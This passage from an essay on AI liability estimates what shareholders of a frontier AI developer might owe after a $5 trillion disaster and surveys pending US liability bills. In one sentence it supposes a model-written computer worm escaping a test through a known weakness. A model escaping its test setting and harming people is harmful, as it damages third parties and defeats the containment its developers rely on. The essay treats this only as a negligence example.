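Someone deciding whether to buy the shares would consider how likely the disaster was as well as how large the bill would be. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the saver's expected bill is about $27 a year, or 0.27 percent of the investment. At 1 percent, it is about $274 a year, or 2.7 percent.

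### Safer models or dearer capital?

At the lower risk, shareholders together would expect to pay $4.8 billion a year. If investors discount the future by 10 percent a year, that would reduce the company's value by about $48 billion, or 2.7 percent. At the higher risk, its value would fall by about $436 billion, or a quarter. To raise the $118 billion that Anthropic received in November, the company would then have to sell a 9 percent stake instead of 6.7 percent. Investors might demand a larger discount than this, because they could owe the money just as the disaster was hurting their other investments.

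A lower share price does not in itself make anyone more careful. Investors who couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones would demand the same return from all of them, just as an insurer that can't see safety spending charges them all the same premium. The industry might shrink, but no company would gain by testing its models more thoroughly.

The charge affects safety only if a company can reduce it. Suppose a $2 billion yearly safety programme would cut the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, and investors can see that it works.

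| Rule | What the programme saves shareholders each year | Worth $2 billion to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $0.9 billion | No |
| Pro rata, and courts collect a quarter | $1.5 billion | No |
| Pro rata, and courts collect half | $2.1 billion | Yes, barely |
| Pro rata, and everyone pays | $3.3 billion | Yes |

Shareholders would want this programme only if courts collected at least about 47 percent of what shareholders owed. Courts collected close to that share from bank shareholders, but those shareholders' liability was capped.

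Investors would also have to judge how much the programme reduced the risk. In their comments on a California policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) call a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. They prefer liability, which a court can decide after the harm has happened. But caution can raise a share price only if investors estimate the risk in advance, so owner liability brings back part of the problem Weil and Arnold want to avoid. Investors have more reason than a tax office to estimate the risk accurately, since their own money is at stake, but they have no better data.

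Founders, like the executives discussed earlier, may still oppose the programme. If they owned 8 percent of the company and had $7 billion outside it, they would bear $160 million of the programme's yearly cost, but the programme would reduce their expected losses by only about $74 million a year.

### Who could pay the $4.8 trillion?

The table lists an illustrative set of owners for the company. The hyperscalers' and founders' stakes match those at Anthropic, and the other stakes are invented. The last column is a guess at what courts could collect.

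| Holder | Stake | Owes | Victims might collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hyperscalers | 28% | $1,344 billion | $1,008 billion |
| Index funds, pension funds and other institutions | 17% | $816 billion | $734 billion |
| Venture and other private funds | 22% | $1,056 billion | $264 billion |
| Foreign state funds | 8% | $384 billion | $192 billion |
| Individual investors | 5% | $240 billion | $96 billion |
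| Employees | 12% | $576 billion | $29 billion |
| Founders | 8% | $384 billion | $7 billion |
| Total | 100% | $4,800 billion | $2,330 billion |

On these guesses, courts would collect 49 percent, and victims would recover about half of their losses instead of 4 percent. If the hyperscalers paid nothing, courts would collect only 28 percent.

Hyperscalers could probably pay a large part of their bill from their other businesses if the disaster came from one company's faulty model. They could pay much less of it if governments responded by shutting down advanced AI, because many of the hyperscalers' data centres would become worthless too.

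Liability might not stop them from investing. With a 14.6 percent stake, Amazon would face an expected bill of $0.7 billion a year at the lower risk and $7 billion at the higher one. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment, according to Fortune (2026). But $12.3 billion of that came from revaluing the holding, and a later fall in Anthropic's value could reverse that gain.

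Index funds could pay by selling their other holdings. If the company made up 2 percent of a fund, the fund would lose that 2 percent and owe another 5.5 percent. Someone with $100,000 in the fund would lose about $7,500, and more if the fund also owned the hyperscalers, since their own bills would lower their share prices.

A less diversified fund could lose most of its assets. capefearadvisors describes a closed-end fund with about 18 percent of its assets in Anthropic, held through a separate vehicle. If this company made up the same share of the fund, the fund would lose that 18 percent of its assets and owe another 49 percent, leaving its investors with about a third of their money.

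Venture funds would often avoid some or all of the liability. A fund that sold its shares before the date that fixes liability would owe nothing, and one that still held them might already have paid out the gains on its other investments to its investors. Suppose a fund has $3 billion of the company's shares and $1 billion of other assets. It would owe $8.2 billion and could pay only $1 billion. If only the fund were liable, victims would not receive the other $7.2 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman would charge that shortfall to the pension schemes and endowments that invested in the fund, so one that had supplied 5 percent of its money would owe about $360 million.

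Foreign state funds could claim immunity, but American law generally lets people sue foreign governments over commercial activities, and buying shares would probably count as one. Collecting damages would be harder. Victims might be able to seize the American assets of a separately organised state fund, but much of a government's other property has stronger protection. A fund that owned 1 percent of the company would owe $48 billion, enough to turn the lawsuit into a diplomatic dispute too.

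Employees could pay very little of what they owed. An engineer with $2 million of shares would lose them, probably lose her job, and owe $5.5 million. Bankruptcy would cap what she paid, and the law protects many people's retirement savings and part of the value of their homes. She might ask for cash instead of shares. That would be a drawback if owning shares gave engineers who understood the danger a reason to speak up.

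### How companies might respond

Borrowing more and selling fewer shares wouldn't reduce the total bill. If half of the company's $1.75 trillion came from lenders, and they were paid before accident victims, as Hansmann and Kraakman propose, the lenders would take the remaining $200 billion. The shareholders would owe the whole $5 trillion on shares worth $875 billion, or $5.71 for every dollar invested. Borrowing would help owners escape liability only if it left the shares with people who couldn't pay.

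A young AI company also can't borrow $875 billion. At 8 percent, the interest would be $70 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at only $3.9 billion.

The company could not avoid liability by using a thinly funded subsidiary either, because the parent, as shareholder, would owe the subsidiary's unpaid damages. It could instead hire independent firms with few assets to run its models for customers, much as large manufacturers may have moved dangerous work to small companies. This is more practical for selling access to a model than for training one, because training costs billions. Victims could still sue the developer if the model itself was faulty.

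State funding is a more serious possibility. At the higher risk, private investors would want an extra 2.7 percent a year to cover their expected liability. A state fund that didn't expect to pay could forgo that extra return, an advantage worth $2.7 billion a year on a $100 billion stake. A government that cared more about technological leadership than profit might invest regardless of the liability rule.

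A company that moved abroad but kept selling to Americans could still be sued in the United States, though collecting from its shareholders could be harder. The move would also be expensive for a company whose staff, customers and suppliers are mostly in the United States. Moving the investors abroad would be easier, as Grundfest warned.

The company could also sell itself to a much richer one. Suppose a hyperscaler whose other businesses are worth $4 trillion buys it, and those businesses keep their value after the disaster. Victims could then collect $4.2 trillion from the combined company, and shareholders would owe the other $800 billion. A saver with $10,000 of the hyperscaler's shares would owe about $1,400.

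Limited liability gives the hyperscaler a reason to remain a minority owner rather than merge with the developer. Pro rata liability would weaken that reason, because solvent shareholders would owe the money in either case. Victims could collect more easily from one rich company than from millions of shareholders. But a rule that encouraged developers to merge with Google or Microsoft would also reduce competition and give a few companies even more control over AI.

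### Lost investment and foreign competition

Supporters of liability can say that it discourages investment only to the extent that investors see a danger. At the lower risk, liability takes 2.7 percent off the company's value, which is less than Anthropic's shares often moved in a day. It takes off a quarter only if investors see a 1 percent chance each year of a $5 trillion disaster, and in that case society should want less investment or much better precautions. Weil and Arnold also point out that liability for extreme harms need not produce constant lawsuits, since the events that trigger it are rare and easy to recognise.

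Opponents of owner liability can use Hou's point that customers and others lose when liability makes a company produce less. Suppose the company's products are worth $500 billion a year more to these people than they pay. If the liability charge shrank the company by 1 percent, they would lose $5 billion a year, slightly more than the expected unpaid harm at the lower risk. At the higher risk, the expected harm is ten times as large, so the argument against liability is much weaker. Opponents therefore need to show both that these benefits are large and that the risk is small.

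Owner liability may also drive customers to a more dangerous foreign company. Suppose it halves the American company's yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, but some of the work moves to a foreign developer whose risk for the same work would be 0.3 percent. Total risk would rise above its original level if more than a fifth of the work moved. If the foreign developer's risk were only 0.1 percent, the move would reduce the benefit of the rule but couldn't reverse it.

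Nobody has measured how much work would move abroad. A price effect of 2.7 percent seems too small to drive away much of the industry, but 25 percent might. The United States could also make foreign developers accept the same liability before selling to Americans. That would protect American companies at home but not in other markets, and it wouldn't stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for its own use.

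### The company must be liable first

All these figures assume that a court orders the company to pay the whole $5 trillion. If the court finds that the company owes nothing, its shareholders owe nothing either.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that courts would hold the company liable for the full amount, and that they could then collect half of what its shareholders owed. At the lower risk, the saver's expected bill would fall from $27 to about $4 a year. The $2 billion safety programme would save shareholders only $1.2 billion, so they would oppose it.

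An American victim today would normally have to prove negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A company would struggle to defend itself if, for example, it asked a model to write a computer worm during a test and the worm escaped through a known weakness. The victim's case would be harder to win if a criminal had used the model, because some courts might decide that the criminal's actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. A victim of an AI-assisted bank theft might never learn that the thief had used AI.

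Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous. Owner liability could make judges more willing to do so, since a judgment would bankrupt savers as well as the company, or less willing, since victims could collect the money.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but courts rarely extend it to new activities. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to apply strict liability to its makers. Companies might also face strict liability if courts treated AI models as defective products. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, most courts that have considered the question have treated software as a product only when it was part of a physical one.

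No court would be able or willing to hold shareholders liable after some disasters, such as human extinction, a collapse of government or a takeover by people who control the courts. Suppose the 0.1 percent yearly risk consists of a 0.08 percent chance of the $5 trillion disaster and a 0.02 percent chance of a disaster of this kind. Shareholders would have no reason to expect to pay for the second. If the company had to choose between two equally expensive safety programmes, one for each risk, owner liability would give it a financial incentive only to reduce the first.

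### American law in December 2026

No American statute makes frontier developers pay for a catastrophe regardless of fault. In August, a selective list of federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026) included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois require transparency and safety reports from the largest developers, and Illinois also requires independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, ABC7 Chicago reported in *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California caps penalties at $1 million, and New York caps them at $3 million for a repeated violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI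 Regulation to Come*. Fines of that size would hardly affect a $1.75 trillion company. The reports could matter more, because they might help victims prove that a developer had ignored a known danger.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a much stronger bill for states to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A company couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers helped build the model, victims could collect the whole sum from any one of them. The bill would also void contracts that made customers cover a developer's liability.

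In the $5 trillion case, victims would no longer have to prove negligence, but they would still collect only $200 billion if no other developer had helped build the model. The bill expressly excludes passive investors and lenders, so Amazon's shares in Anthropic would not by themselves make Amazon liable. It covers anyone who controls a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over its AI work, so a court might hold a parent company liable, or perhaps a founder who was also chief executive.

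A companion proposal, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would bring frontier models under states' existing product liability laws. A separate New York bill would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the model. It has been in committee since January, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make developers easier to sue:

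- The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. It covers defective designs and failures to warn, among other things, as Leake & Andersson explain in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
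- A bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced around October 1 would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal courts, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- The CLAIM Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on October 7, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

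Other bills would protect developers. The best known, Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a developer from liability if it had published and followed a safety plan, published a report on the model, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would cover disasters involving weapons of mass destruction, and those in which a model acting without meaningful human control did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If the $5 trillion disaster met those conditions, the company would owe nothing, and neither would its shareholders under any pro rata rule.

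*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI told Munis that it wanted state laws to inform a national framework that would help keep the United States in the lead. In May, it told the Illinois Senate that it had backed the bill for reasons other than the liability shield, which it did not support (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). OpenAI also joined Anthropic in supporting SB 315, which Pritzker signed into law.

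In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower federal liability shield for developers of AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. It would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. Weil and Arnold warn against shielding companies from liability in exchange for transparency and outside evaluation, because a protected company would have little reason to take precautions that the law didn't specifically require.

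Congress could also stop states from acting. Roll Call (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would block state laws on AI development for three years. That would probably prevent a state from adopting the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill in that period. In return, developers would face audits, incident reporting and civil penalties, Trahan's office writes in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House.

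In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The senators had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue a developer that broke the duty, or whether the bill would displace state tort law.

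Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Like the bills already before Congress, these target AI companies, not their shareholders.
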